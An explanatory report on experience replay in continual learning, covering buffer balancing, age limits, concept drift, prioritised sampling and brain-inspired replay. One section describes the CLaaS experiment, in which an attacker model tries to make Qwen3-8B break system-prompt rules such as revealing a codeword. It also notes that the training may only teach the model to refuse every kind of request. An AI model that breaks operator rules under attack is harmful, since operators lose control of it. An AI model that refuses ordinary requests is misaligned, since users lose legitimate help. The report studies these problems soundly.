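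These accuracy figures come from test sets with roughly equal numbers of each class, which favours a balanced buffer. The payments company sees thousands of ordinary payments for each fraud, and a model trained on equal numbers of both may flag far too many ordinary payments as fraud. Chrysakis and Moens acknowledge that balancing the buffer assumes all classes are equally important and equally hard to learn. They assume this because they lack better information, and say the rule is easy to change when an operator knows more. Balancing also requires knowing each event's class when the event arrives, but a fraud report may come weeks after the payment.

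The buffer's class proportions can also be set between those of the stream and an equal split. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* modifies reservoir sampling so that the proportions approach a target distribution. The payments company could, for example, aim for 2% fraud, which would give the model enough fraud to train on without filling half the buffer with it.

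### How long to reuse a model's own responses

A stored example can also become outdated because the model has changed. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the example is then off-policy. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, most such training on LLMs uses fresh responses for a few updates and then discards them. Generating more responses is fairly easy in simulation, but each interaction in deployment happens only once, so there is more reason to reuse its record.

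*CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested how long to keep such records. Its system connects to an application through an ordinary chat interface. In the June 2026 experiment, an open model, Qwen3-8B, faced 100 adversarial scenarios in five groups of 20. Each scenario gave Qwen several rules in its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Another model, the attacker, then had up to three attempts to make Qwen break a rule, and was told after each one whether it had succeeded. A program scored Qwen's response 1 if it kept all the rules and 0 otherwise.

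Each scored response went into a buffer with 512 slots. Whenever the buffer held at least 32 responses, training could draw 32 of them with equal probability and update a LoRA adapter. Meanwhile, Qwen kept answering new attacks, and each updated adapter replaced the old one when it was ready. The system deleted the oldest responses if the buffer overflowed, and it also deleted any response that exceeded an age limit, measured in weight updates since the response was collected. Since 100 scenarios with at most three attempts each yield at most 300 responses, the buffer should never have overflowed, and only the age limit should have removed responses.

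To allow for stale data, the system calculates an importance weight for each stored response:

ρ = π_now(y | x) / π_then(y | x).

This is the probability of response y to prompt x under the current model, divided by its probability at collection. Training then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected, and "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a successful response has no further effect on the weights once it is 20% more likely than it was at collection. Replay therefore can't keep reinforcing the same success without limit. But the ratio corrects only for changes in the model since collection. It does nothing about the mix of events in the buffer, which in this experiment contained only attacks.

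Fallah and colleagues compared three training methods. PPO and REINFORCE++ learn from the numerical score. SDPO is a form of self-distillation whose teacher also sees written feedback on the response. The researchers also tested leaving the weights unchanged and putting feedback from past attacks into the model's context. The figures below are averages over nine runs. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on an earlier group to the final score on that group.

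| Method | Final defence success, all groups | Success on groups not yet reached | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – | – |
| Feedback in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

The final score of 75.2%, up from 27.2%, covers the same 100 scenarios the model met in training, so the 61.2% on groups it had not yet reached is a better guide to how it would handle new scenarios. Putting past feedback in the context didn't help. Fallah and colleagues suggest this is because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to keep every rule, and each new scenario combines rules in new ways.

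Replay accounted for much of the improvement. The next table gives final defence success for different age limits.

| Age limit, in updates | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.2% | 35.8% | 43.9% | collapsed |
| SDPO | 45.3% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 75.2% |

With an age limit of one update, the system discards responses before it can learn much from them. REINFORCE++ improved as the limit rose to 25, but at 50 training became unstable and performance collapsed. SDPO was still improving at 50. Fallah and colleagues attribute this to its teacher, which changes slowly along with the model and so gives a better reference point than probabilities recorded at collection. All three methods were most sensitive to the age limit and the learning rate (the size of each update). An operator would therefore have to find a safe limit by experiment, and setting it too high could ruin the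 model.

Neither the main experiment nor the appendix tests ordinary helpfulness, so it is unknown how much the improved defence reduces it. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the rules are never to reveal a codeword, always to use formal English and to refuse requests for code. A model that answered every message with a formal refusal would satisfy all three. The feedback that SDPO's teacher receives after a failure also describes the user's message as an adversarial attack, and every user in training was an attacker. A run with harmless requests mixed in would show whether the model had learned to recognise attacks or only to refuse more requests of every kind. The forgetting score can't show this because it compares only groups of attacks.

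An age limit of 25 updates is not a general rule. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same question. Over 4,096 updates, the model averaged 48.0% on five mathematics tests when it generated new training answers every 1,024 updates, and 45.7% when it used a single set of answers throughout. Stale answers remained useful for far longer than in the CLaaS experiment, although occasional fresh ones helped. Updates in the two experiments differ in size, so the counts aren't directly comparable. The mathematics problems also stayed the same, whereas the CLaaS attacker adapted to Qwen.

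An explicit age limit controls how long data stays in the buffer, whereas a FIFO buffer of fixed size covers a longer or shorter period depending on how quickly new data arrives. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), the number of new responses entering the buffer varies as the model gets better at the problems. The method therefore sets the limit by age and deletes every response after ten training steps. It also includes all the fresh responses in each update and draws the replayed ones separately, so old data can't crowd out the new. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a gradual limit by lowering a response's priority as it ages and deleting the lowest-priority response when the buffer is full.

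### Replacing examples that are no longer true

An age limit works less well when the world has changed, because an example's age doesn't show whether it is still correct. A year-old example of fraud may still be typical, while last week's answers about refunds are wrong if the policy changed yesterday. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, studied this problem with a simulated recommendation system. ("Concept drift" is the usual term for what this report calls world drift.) They labelled some kinds of image as liked and others as disliked, introduced the kinds one at a time, and in some runs later reversed some of the labels, as if the user's tastes had changed.

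Their remedy, the reactive subspace buffer, groups similar examples into clusters and keeps a list of recent labeled examples for each. When a new example falls inside a cluster but has the opposite label, it at first goes only into that list. Once enough recent labels disagree with the old one, the whole cluster switches label and takes its examples from the recent list. The method splits clusters whose recent labels are mixed, and replays examples from them less often until it does. If 55 of the last 100 labels are "like" and 45 are "dislike", the chance of replaying an example from that cluster is tanh(4 × 0.10), or 38%. With a 90–10 split it is almost 100%.

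The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images as a fraction of that of a network retrained offline after each new batch.

| Buffer | Labels stay the same | Some labels reverse |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Keep the oldest examples | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Keep the newest examples | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Clusters with fixed labels | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Reactive subspace buffer | 0.97 | 0.95 |

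When labels reversed, keeping the oldest examples was slightly worse than having no replay, because the model kept training on the old labels. Keeping the newest examples helped a lot, but it discarded examples of older kinds of image whose labels were still correct. The reactive buffer did well because it replaced only the examples whose labels had changed. The test is harsh, though, because every affected label switches to its exact opposite, and real preferences rarely change so cleanly.

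*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which the label stays the same but the things it describes change. In its method, adaptive memory realignment (AMR), a drift detector compares new examples of a class with the stored ones. If they differ enough, the system deletes every stored example of that class and refills the same slots with new labelled examples, leaving the other classes alone.

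Ashrafee and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of the directions in which old and new examples push the weights. If G_old and G_new are these directions, and α is the fraction of the class's stored examples that are up to date, the combined push from new data and replay is

(1 + α) · G_new + (1 − α) · G_old.

With no replacements, α is 0 and the two count equally, so they can cancel out. Complete replacement removes the old direction, but it takes a long time in an ordinary reservoir. In the burst example, the 1,000 events after the first 100,000 would replace only about ten of the reservoir's 1,000 examples, and turnover slows further as the stream gets longer.

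In Ashrafee and colleagues' main tests, classes the network had already learned reappeared with scrambled images. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 slots, plain replay reached 66.2% accuracy without drift and 36.1% after two rounds of it. AMR raised this to 65.3%, slightly above the 63.2% from relearning on a full set of new labelled images. Plain replay lost more accuracy to drift with a larger buffer, falling 30 points with 5,000 slots and 5 points with 500, from 34.4% to 29.3%. Ashrafee and colleagues suspect that a small buffer lets the network forget the outdated images sooner. The larger buffer still gave better final accuracy in this test.

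Refilling a class's buffer slots helps little if the class has too few slots. On a 200-class set of photographs, a 500-slot buffer holds only two or three images per class, and several replay methods failed to recover with AMR. After four rounds of drift, one method scored 4.7% with AMR and 6.9% without it.

Natural drift is usually milder than scrambled pixels. When Ashrafee and colleagues used photographs from about 2004–2005 and then from 2012–2014, plain replay's accuracy fell only from 45.0% without drift to 44.3% with it. AMR raised accuracy to 51.5%, higher than without drift, so the fresh examples must have helped in some way besides repairing the damage. The researchers' original detector caught only about half of these shifts, so they had to use a different one for this test. A missed shift leaves outdated examples in the buffer, and a false alarm deletes good ones and requires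 new labels.

*Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation* (Du, 2025) describes a method that searches a FIFO buffer for past events similar to each new one and trains on them together, without needing a detector. Replay alone raised final accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5% on a stream of electricity prices and from 68.6% to 73.9% on one of electricity use, but lowered it from 71.2% to 71.0% on a noisy stream of flight delays. Adding a time window, a similarity test and a lower weight for old examples removed the loss on flight delays but also reduced the gain on electricity use. In a single run on the price data, leaving out the time window made no difference to accuracy, so the test gives no evidence that limiting the age of replayed events helped.

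Drift-triggered replacement might not respond to the burst of 50 incidents. AMR's detector compares examples within a class, so it wouldn't detect drift if the new incidents resemble the old ones and are just more numerous. If they are a new kind of fraud, AMR would delete all 149 stored incidents from a class-balanced buffer, with only 50 new ones to replace them. The deleted incidents would include the 99 older cases, even if that kind of fraud was still going on or later returned. Ashrafee and colleagues recognise this risk when old and new forms of a class overlap. A payments company could reduce it by storing each known kind of fraud as a separate class, so that a new kind doesn't displace the others.

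## How prioritised sampling multiplies rare events

After choosing which events to keep in the buffer, the operator has to decide how often training draws each one. Prioritised replay draws events more often if the model predicted them badly. These often include rare events, because the model has trained on few examples of them.

### The sampling rule and the case for it

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced the rule that became standard in reinforcement learning. Their agents played video games and learned a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, meaning the total reward the agent expects after taking that action. Each stored event, or transition, records a situation, the action taken, the reward r and the next situation s′. The agent's error on it is the temporal-difference (TD) error,

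δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are the target: the reward that arrived plus what the agent now expects to follow. The last term is what it had predicted.

Transition i gets the priority p_i = |δ_i| + ε, and training draws it with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α.

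The small constant ε gives even perfectly predicted transitions some chance of being replayed. The exponent α sets how strongly priority affects sampling, from uniform sampling at 0 to sampling in proportion to priority at 1.

Suppose the payments company uses this rule with α = 0.6. In the earlier example, a missed fraud had an error of 0.99, which is 19.8 times as large as the 0.05 error of a correctly judged payment. Training would therefore draw the fraud about six times as often (19.8^0.6). Each draw would also change the weights 19.8 times as much, so the fraud would have about 119 times the influence of the correctly judged payment.

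Uniform replay may hardly ever draw a rare but informative event. Schaul and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step. A wrong choice ends the game, and only a perfect run earns a reward. With 16 steps, a memory of every possible run contains 131,070 transitions, only one of which carries a reward, so uniform replay draws it once in 131,070 draws on average. Until then, every reward the agent replays is zero. Prioritised replay reduced the number of updates needed to learn the game by orders of magnitude. The same argument applies to a deployed model with one record of a serious fault among 100,000 routine ones.

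Random draws reduce two problems that arise when the system always replays the event with the largest error. The system recalculates an event's error only when it replays the event, so one that started with a small error might never be replayed. Training would also keep returning to a small set of events and overfit to them. New events enter with the highest priority so far, and recent events also tend to have larger errors, so prioritised sampling favours recent events as well as surprising ones.

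The 2015 evidence came from Atari games. DQN, DeepMind's game-playing system, kept its last million transitions and replayed each one eight times on average. Adding priorities improved its score on 41 of 49 games and raised the median from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance. This version reduced α to zero during training instead of using importance weights. Adding both priorities and importance weights to Double DQN, an improved system, raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and the agent matched plain Double DQN after 38% of the training time. Each score came from a single training run.

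These systems also clipped rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, which limited how surprising any single event could be. Schaul and colleagues suspect this is why prioritising events by the rank of their errors, which should cope better with outliers, worked about as well as prioritising them by the size of their errors.

### Correcting with importance weights

To offset the skewed training mix, Schaul and colleagues give each update an importance weight,

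w_i = (N · P(i))^(−β),

where N is the number of events in the buffer. Under uniform sampling, P(i) is 1/N and every weight is 1. An event drawn at six times the uniform rate gets a weight of 1/6 if β = 1, about 0.49 if β = 0.4, and 1 if β = 0. Taken together, sampling and weighting multiply an event's influence by an amount proportional to p_i^(α(1 − β)), so the extra influence disappears only at β = 1.

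Even with full correction, priorities affect how the model learns. Training takes many small steps on a badly predicted event, where uniform replay would take a few large ones. Schaul and colleagues consider this safer because the calculated direction of an update is reliable only for small changes in the weights.

For the proportional version, "Prioritized Experience Replay" started β at 0.4 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias does little harm while the agent is still changing quickly. A model that trains every night has no end of training, so its operator has to either choose a fixed β or keep restarting the schedule and accept the bias each time.

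Two other distortions remain even at β = 1. The weights restore the proportions of the buffer, which may differ from those of live traffic. For the payments company, they would cancel the rule's roughly sixfold oversampling of the missed fraud but not the filter's factor of 90. They also don't correct for changes in the model since it produced a response, as the probability ratio in the CLaaS experiment does. A system that uses both priorities and old responses may need both corrections, but *ExGRPO* (2025), a paper on replay for reasoning models, notes that several recent methods omit importance weighting for off-policy data.

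The usual implementation weakens the correction further. It divides each weight by the largest weight in the batch (the examples used for one update) to prevent very large updates. With a batch of one, every weight would be 1, whatever the value of β.

### The outlier bandit

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, September 2026) tests how this rule handles rare, extreme outcomes. Its simplest test is a bandit, a problem with a single situation and a choice of actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The risky one gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1 and the agent should choose the safe action.

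Suppose that 1% of the stored risky outcomes are jackpots and that the agent already values the risky action correctly, at 1. Its error is 99 on a jackpot and 1 on any other outcome. With α = 0.6, training draws each jackpot 99^0.6 ≈ 15.8 times as often as each zero, so jackpots make up

(0.01 × 15.8) / (0.01 × 15.8 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 13.7%

of the replays of that action. Its average target is therefore 13.7, when it should be 1. Partial correction with β = 0.4 brings this down to about 5.0, which still makes the gamble look better than the safe action. With β = 1 and weights that aren't divided by the largest in the batch, the average returns to 1.

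These figures are a snapshot. As the estimate rises, the error on jackpots shrinks, the error on zeros grows, and the priorities change. With squared error as the loss, the estimate q comes to rest where the upward and downward pushes balance:

0.01 × (100 − q)^k = 0.99 × q^k, with k = 1 + α(1 − β).

The table shows both calculations for α = 0.6, assuming that priorities are always up to date.

| β | Average target with the estimate at 1 | Where the estimate comes to rest |
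|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The experiments fit this calculation well. With β fixed at 0.4, the jackpots' share of risky replays was 6.2 percentage points above their share of the buffer, compared with a calculated 6.1 points at the resting estimate of 3.3. The agent earned an average of 1.02 per round over training, so it must have gambled almost throughout. At β = 0.7, where the two actions look about equally good, it averaged 1.71. At β = 1 it averaged 1.98, about as much as with uniform replay.

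When β rose from 0.4 towards 1 during training, prioritised replay averaged 1.59, compared with 1.97 for uniform replay. Both ended at the ideal 2.00, so in this setting the distortion only delayed the right answer.

### Choosing a situation and choosing an outcome within it

Prioritised replay returns more often to some situations and actions than to others, and for each situation and action it favours the most surprising outcomes. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof argue that the extra practice in difficult situations is often useful. But the skewed mix of outcomes misleads the agent about what usually happens in those situations.

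If u_i = p_i^α, and s_g is the sum of u_i over all the events in group g, the two effects separate exactly:

P(group g) = s_g / S and P(event i, given group g) = u_i / s_g,

where S is the sum over the whole buffer. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof keep the group probabilities and propose three ways to restore the mix within a group:

- SAMPLE draws an event by priority, then trains on a randomly chosen event from the same group.
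- AVG trains on the average target of all the events in the group, or of a random subset.
- MODEL counts how often each outcome has occurred in the group and draws one in proportion to those counts.

In the bandit, all three still let the agent revisit the risky action often, but they give jackpots no more weight than their share of the stored outcomes.

The experiments also included two small games. In TwoChains, a safe route gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps, and a risky route gives a reward of 80 with probability 0.01 after two steps. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and falling into a hole gives −300. Each move goes in the intended direction 99% of the time, so most of the alarming events are rare slips. The table shows averages over ten runs in which β rose during training.

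| Measure | Uniform | Prioritised | SAMPLE | AVG | MODEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, return over training | 1.97 | 1.59 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| TwoChains, return over training | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| FrozenLake, return over training | 8.8 | −8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 12.9 |
| FrozenLake, success late in training | 86% | 62% | 87% | 83% | 88% |

The corrections undid most of the harm from prioritisation but were not clearly better than uniform replay, especially given the standard errors of 3 to 5 points in the FrozenLake returns.

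Ordinary tuning could also narrow the gaps. With α fixed at 0.6, raising β from 0.4 to 1 cut SAMPLE's lead over prioritised replay from 0.954 to −0.007 in the bandit and from 0.128 to 0.001 in TwoChains. In FrozenLake, the difference fell from 21.4 to 1.9, but the results were too variable to establish a lead at either setting. With both α and β at 1, SAMPLE's FrozenLake average was 9.6 points lower than prioritised replay's.

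Situations rarely repeat exactly in larger problems. For MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the researchers therefore trained an encoder to sort screens into a limited number of codes and grouped events with the same code and action. They then added rare penalties during training. Each positive reward lost 30 points with probability 0.02 and otherwise gained about 0.61, which left its average unchanged. They tested all agents on the normal game, without the penalties. The table shows average test scores over the course of training, first for agents trained without penalties and then for those trained with them.

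| Game | Uniform | Prioritised | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23.7 → 22.1 | 23.0 → 6.7 | 23.4 → 22.8 |
| Breakout | 17.2 → 13.7 | 19.2 → 14.7 | 19.2 → 14.6 |
| Freeway | 53.0 → 49.1 | 49.8 → 1.8 | 51.7 → 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 32.6 → 26.7 | 34.0 → 2.1 | 35.6 → 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 83.4 → 73.9 | 67.9 → 19.6 | 79.2 → 75.6 |

In four of the five games, prioritised replay lost most of its score, although the penalties had not changed what any action was worth on average. The bandit calculation may explain this, since at β = 0.4 the estimate for a reward of 1 would settle near zero, and the agent would have little incentive to score. SAMPLE prevented most of the loss. But uniform replay did about as well as SAMPLE in three of those four games and clearly better in Freeway, so the results don't show that an operator facing rare, extreme outcomes needs priorities. The researchers chose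 each method's learning rate on the normal games, and tuning it on the games with penalties might have helped prioritised replay.

### A large error can be a lesson or only noise

A model can make a large error because its estimate is wrong, in which case more practice helps, or because the outcome is unpredictable. A jackpot produces an error of 99 even when the agent values the gamble perfectly. Schaul and colleagues recognised this weakness of prioritising by error in 2015. They tried ranking events by how much the error had changed since the last replay and found no improvement, but their games contained little randomness.

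Average squared error is the squared distance between the agent's estimate and the true value, plus the variance of the payoff. If the agent values the risky action at 5 and its true value is 1, the squared distance is (5 − 1)² = 16. The variance is 99, so the average squared error is 115, of which learning can remove only 16. Researchers call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatoric uncertainty. How much error falls into each part depends on what the model can observe. A fraud may look random among otherwise identical payments until the company starts recording which device made each one.

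Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, replace the error with a priority based on both kinds of uncertainty:

p = ½ log(1 + E/A),

where E estimates the epistemic part and A the aleatoric part. With E = 1, the priority is about 0.35 when A = 1 but only 0.005 when A = 100, because one more noisy observation reveals little about the average. E alone did not work well as a priority in practice.

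The agent estimates these quantities with ten output heads. Each head learns from a different random part of the data and predicts a range of possible returns. A is the spread of the heads' average prediction. E combines the disagreement between heads with the squared gap between their average prediction and the event's target.

In one test, five actions had the same average payoff but standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 2.1. Replay with error-based priorities kept sampling the noisiest action, while replay with the new priorities learned the averages almost as well as replay with priorities based on the true distance from the mean. In a maze with noisy rewards near the start and a large, reliable one at the end, error-based replay still beat uniform replay, and the new method beat both. The new method also had a higher median score over 57 Atari games than an otherwise identical ensemble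 with error-based priorities, though it did worse on some games, such as Breakout. Those results are averages of only three runs. The ten heads increased computing time by about 12% on a GPU and 60% on a CPU.

The method may replay noisy situations less often without correcting the mix of outcomes inside them. Suppose that all ten heads in the outlier bandit have learned the risky action's true average and variance. The gap term in E still uses each event's own target, so it is 99² for a jackpot and 1 for a zero. The priorities are about 2.3 and 0.005 respectively. With α = 0.6 and no importance weights, jackpots would make up about 29% of the action's replays, twice their share under error-based priorities. These figures are calculated from the published formula, and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues did not test this case. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof consider uncertainty-based priorities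 complementary to their own correction, which could restore the outcome mix after the priorities have selected a situation.

### Why sampling and loss have to match

How much an event affects the model depends on how often training draws it and how hard each draw pushes the weights. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that an operator can trade one for the other. Prioritised sampling with one loss gives the same average update as uniform sampling with another, provided that for every event

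push under uniform sampling = (priority / average priority) × push under prioritised sampling.

For a loss proportional to |δ|^τ, the rule of Schaul and colleagues has the same effect as uniform sampling with a loss proportional to

|δ|^(τ + α − αβ).

Squared error raises the error to the power τ = 2, and the mean minimises it. The median minimises the loss when the power is 1, and powers above 2 give outliers more influence than they have on the mean. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, prioritised replay turns squared error into a loss with a power of 2.36. The bandit's estimate settles at 3.3, the value that minimises this loss.

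Oversampling therefore need not distort an estimate. Suppose the agent uses absolute error, for which τ = 1, with α = 1 and no importance weights. If it values the gamble at 1, half of the replayed risky outcomes will be jackpots, 50 times their true share. But absolute error produces updates of the same size however large the mistake, so the upward and downward updates cancel and the estimate stays at 1. An auditor who looked only at how often training drew each event would wrongly conclude that the estimate was distorted.

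Fujimoto and colleagues also show that, among all combinations of update size and sampling rate that give the same average update, equal-sized updates with unequal sampling produce the least noise. But the reduction in noise is often small, and in some environments uniform sampling with a modified loss performed just as well as prioritised sampling. Some of the benefit that researchers had credited to replaying important events therefore came from the change in the effective loss.

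A loss that limits the influence of large errors can cause the opposite mistake, giving rare events too little weight. The Huber loss behaves like squared error for errors below a threshold and like absolute error for larger ones. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculate that with a threshold of 1 and events sampled at their true frequencies, an agent trained with this loss would value the gamble at about 0.01, almost ignoring the jackpots. That does no harm in the bandit, where the safe action is better anyway, but an agent that had to weigh a rare disaster would badly underestimate it.

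### From games to classifiers and language models

Prioritised replay doesn't transfer reliably even within reinforcement learning. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues, 2022) studies systems for continuous control, such as simulated robots, in which one network (the critic) estimates the value of actions and another (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Earlier studies had found that prioritising events by error considerably reduced these systems' performance. Saglam and colleagues argue that a large error means the critic's estimate for an event is unreliable, so training the actor on that event may make its choices worse. They train the critic on high-error events, the actor on low-error ones, and both on uniformly sampled events for part of each batch. This method beat ordinary prioritised replay on every task they tried.

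In supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, prioritised sampling helps most clearly when rare classes are learnable and the operator wants them to count equally. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 but none of 5 to 9. Prioritised sampling made fewer mistakes than uniform sampling and came close to a model whose developers had given the rare digits 100 times the weight. But the test set was balanced, as in Chrysakis and Moens's experiments, so it favoured methods that give rare classes extra influence. In a fraud model, that extra influence could inflate risk scores. Prioritised sampling can also replay wrongly labelled examples too often, because their error, and therefore their priority, can stay high until the model memorises the wrong answers.

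In a continual learning study, *Non-Uniform Memory Sampling in Experience Replay*, Krutsylo (2025) kept the contents of a buffer fixed and tried 50 random sets of sampling weights. With 500 slots, the best set reached 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, against 41.3% for uniform sampling. But Krutsylo chose the best set afterwards by its final accuracy. The uniform runs had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, and the best of 50 results with that much random variation would typically be about four points above average, so most of the gain could be luck. The better runs also had a lower average loss on the replayed examples, and the best set's weights were only moderately related to loss, so the experiment doesn't support choosing the examples with the largest errors.

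*SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for language models. The method trains an LLM on a series of tasks and stores the text sequences with the highest surprise. A sequence's surprise is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. The buffer holds 2% of the data and reserves an equal share for each task, so one unusual task can't fill it. Training then mixes the stored sequences with new data, without importance weights.

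Hazard and colleagues report that storing the most surprising examples for replay beat random selection and gave the best results so far on a series of 15 text tasks. Combined with a second set of adapter weights, updated slowly towards the first, it gained up to five accuracy points over earlier methods. They acknowledge two earlier comparisons, one in reinforcement learning and one with language models, in which storing the most surprising examples did poorly and reservoir sampling did better. Their method uses known task boundaries to set its quotas, and a deployment log without those boundaries would need another way to set them. Selecting by surprise also can't separate rare, useful examples from garbled ones, and a few examples that cause large weight updates may change an LLM's behaviour well beyond their own subject.

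When LLMs learn by reinforcement, priority usually depends on a response's advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* replays individual answers with large advantages, whether positive or negative. If one of eight answers to a mathematics problem is correct, its score is 7/8 above the group's average and each wrong answer's is 1/8 below, so the rare success has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's. The method beat both ordinary GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics tests with three sizes of model. A rare success in mathematics is usually worth learning from because a program can check the answer, but a rare angry reply from a user may reveal a real fault or only that user's mood.

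We often can't tell from deployment records which it was. The corrections of Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof need several outcomes from the same situation and action, but most chatbot responses get at most one reaction. Grouping similar conversations would supply more outcomes but could mix users who want different things. Priorities also go out of date faster in LLMs. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* describes their policies as changing much faster than those of classic game-playing agents, so a stored priority may soon reflect a mistake the current model no longer makes.

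## Replay modelled on biological memory, and agents that store episodes

Animals also have to learn new things without erasing old ones, and many replay methods draw on theories of how animal brains do this. Some AI agents use only part of the idea, storing past episodes and consulting them while their weights stay fixed. A single unusual event can still change how such an agent behaves.

### A fast store and a slow learner

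Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explained this pattern by proposing two learning systems. The hippocampus stores an episode quickly by changing its own synapses, the connections between nerve cells. It later helps reactivate the episode in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each reactivation changes the synapses there a little. In their account, remote memories depend on these accumulated changes, so they can survive without the hippocampus.

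*Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems* explains that, in this theory, the hippocampus keeps even similar events distinct, so that storing one doesn't overwrite another. The neocortex represents similar events in overlapping ways, which helps it generalise, but networks with overlapping representations are prone to catastrophic forgetting. According to *A complementary systems account of word learning*, such a network can therefore learn something new only over many presentations, interleaved with examples of what it already knows. The theory holds that the brain does much of this interleaving offline, for instance during sleep.

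If each reactivation closes 1% of the remaining gap between what the slow system has learned and the episode, 100 reactivations close 63% of the original gap and 300 close 95%. An event that the brain never replays leaves almost nothing in the slow system, so the choice of what to replay largely determines what that system learns.

Engineers usually copy the division of labour and the interleaving. A replay buffer stands in for the hippocampus and the network's weights for the neocortex. Some also copy the different learning speeds, as SuRe does with a second set of adapter weights that it updates slowly. *A complementary learning systems approach to temporal difference learning* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2020) uses a fast store that also learns. The store is a self-organising map, a grid of units that comes to represent different regions of the input, and it is paired with a deep reinforcement-learning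 network.

The division of labour between memory systems is less clear in the brain than in engineered systems. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* cites research suggesting that the hippocampus also does some abstraction, whereas an ordinary buffer only holds records. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* discusses a rival account, multiple trace theory, in which retrieving a memory creates another trace of it in the hippocampus, and some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life.

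### Which experiences the brain replays

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular location, so a run along a track activates the cells in order. During rest or sleep, the same cells often fire again in the same order or in reverse, much faster than during the run. Neuroscientists call this hippocampal replay.

Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain replays experiences in order of usefulness. As *Exploring replay* explains, each replayed experience in their model updates the estimated value of one action in one situation, and the update matters if it changes what the animal would do there. The priority is

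usefulness = gain × need,

where gain is the improvement in the animal's choices and need is how often it can expect to be in that situation again.

Suppose replaying an experience at one junction of a maze would lead a rat to a choice worth 4 more units of food per visit, but the rat expects to make only half a visit. The usefulness of that replay is 4 × 0.5 = 2. An experience at another junction, with a gain of 1 and six expected visits, has a usefulness of 6, so it is replayed first. Error-based priority would favour a surprising shock even if replaying it wouldn't change any choice and so had no gain.

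Mattar and Daw's updates also draw on the animal's internal model of its surroundings. If that model has the right outcome frequencies, the animal can revisit a situation many times without exaggerating its rare outcomes. Error-based replay, by contrast, exaggerated the jackpots in the bandit example.

The theory predicts mostly forward replay before a run, when the places ahead are about to matter, and reverse replay after it, when an unexpected outcome changes the value of the places just passed. *Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* says the theory explains a wide variety of behaviour and neural recordings. However, *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* objects that it is unclear how a biological network could calculate these priorities. It also finds an artefact in the published implementation. The program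 gives every step a small minimum gain, because a gain of zero would make the product zero. It then adds up the gains along a sequence, so longer sequences score higher merely because of their length.

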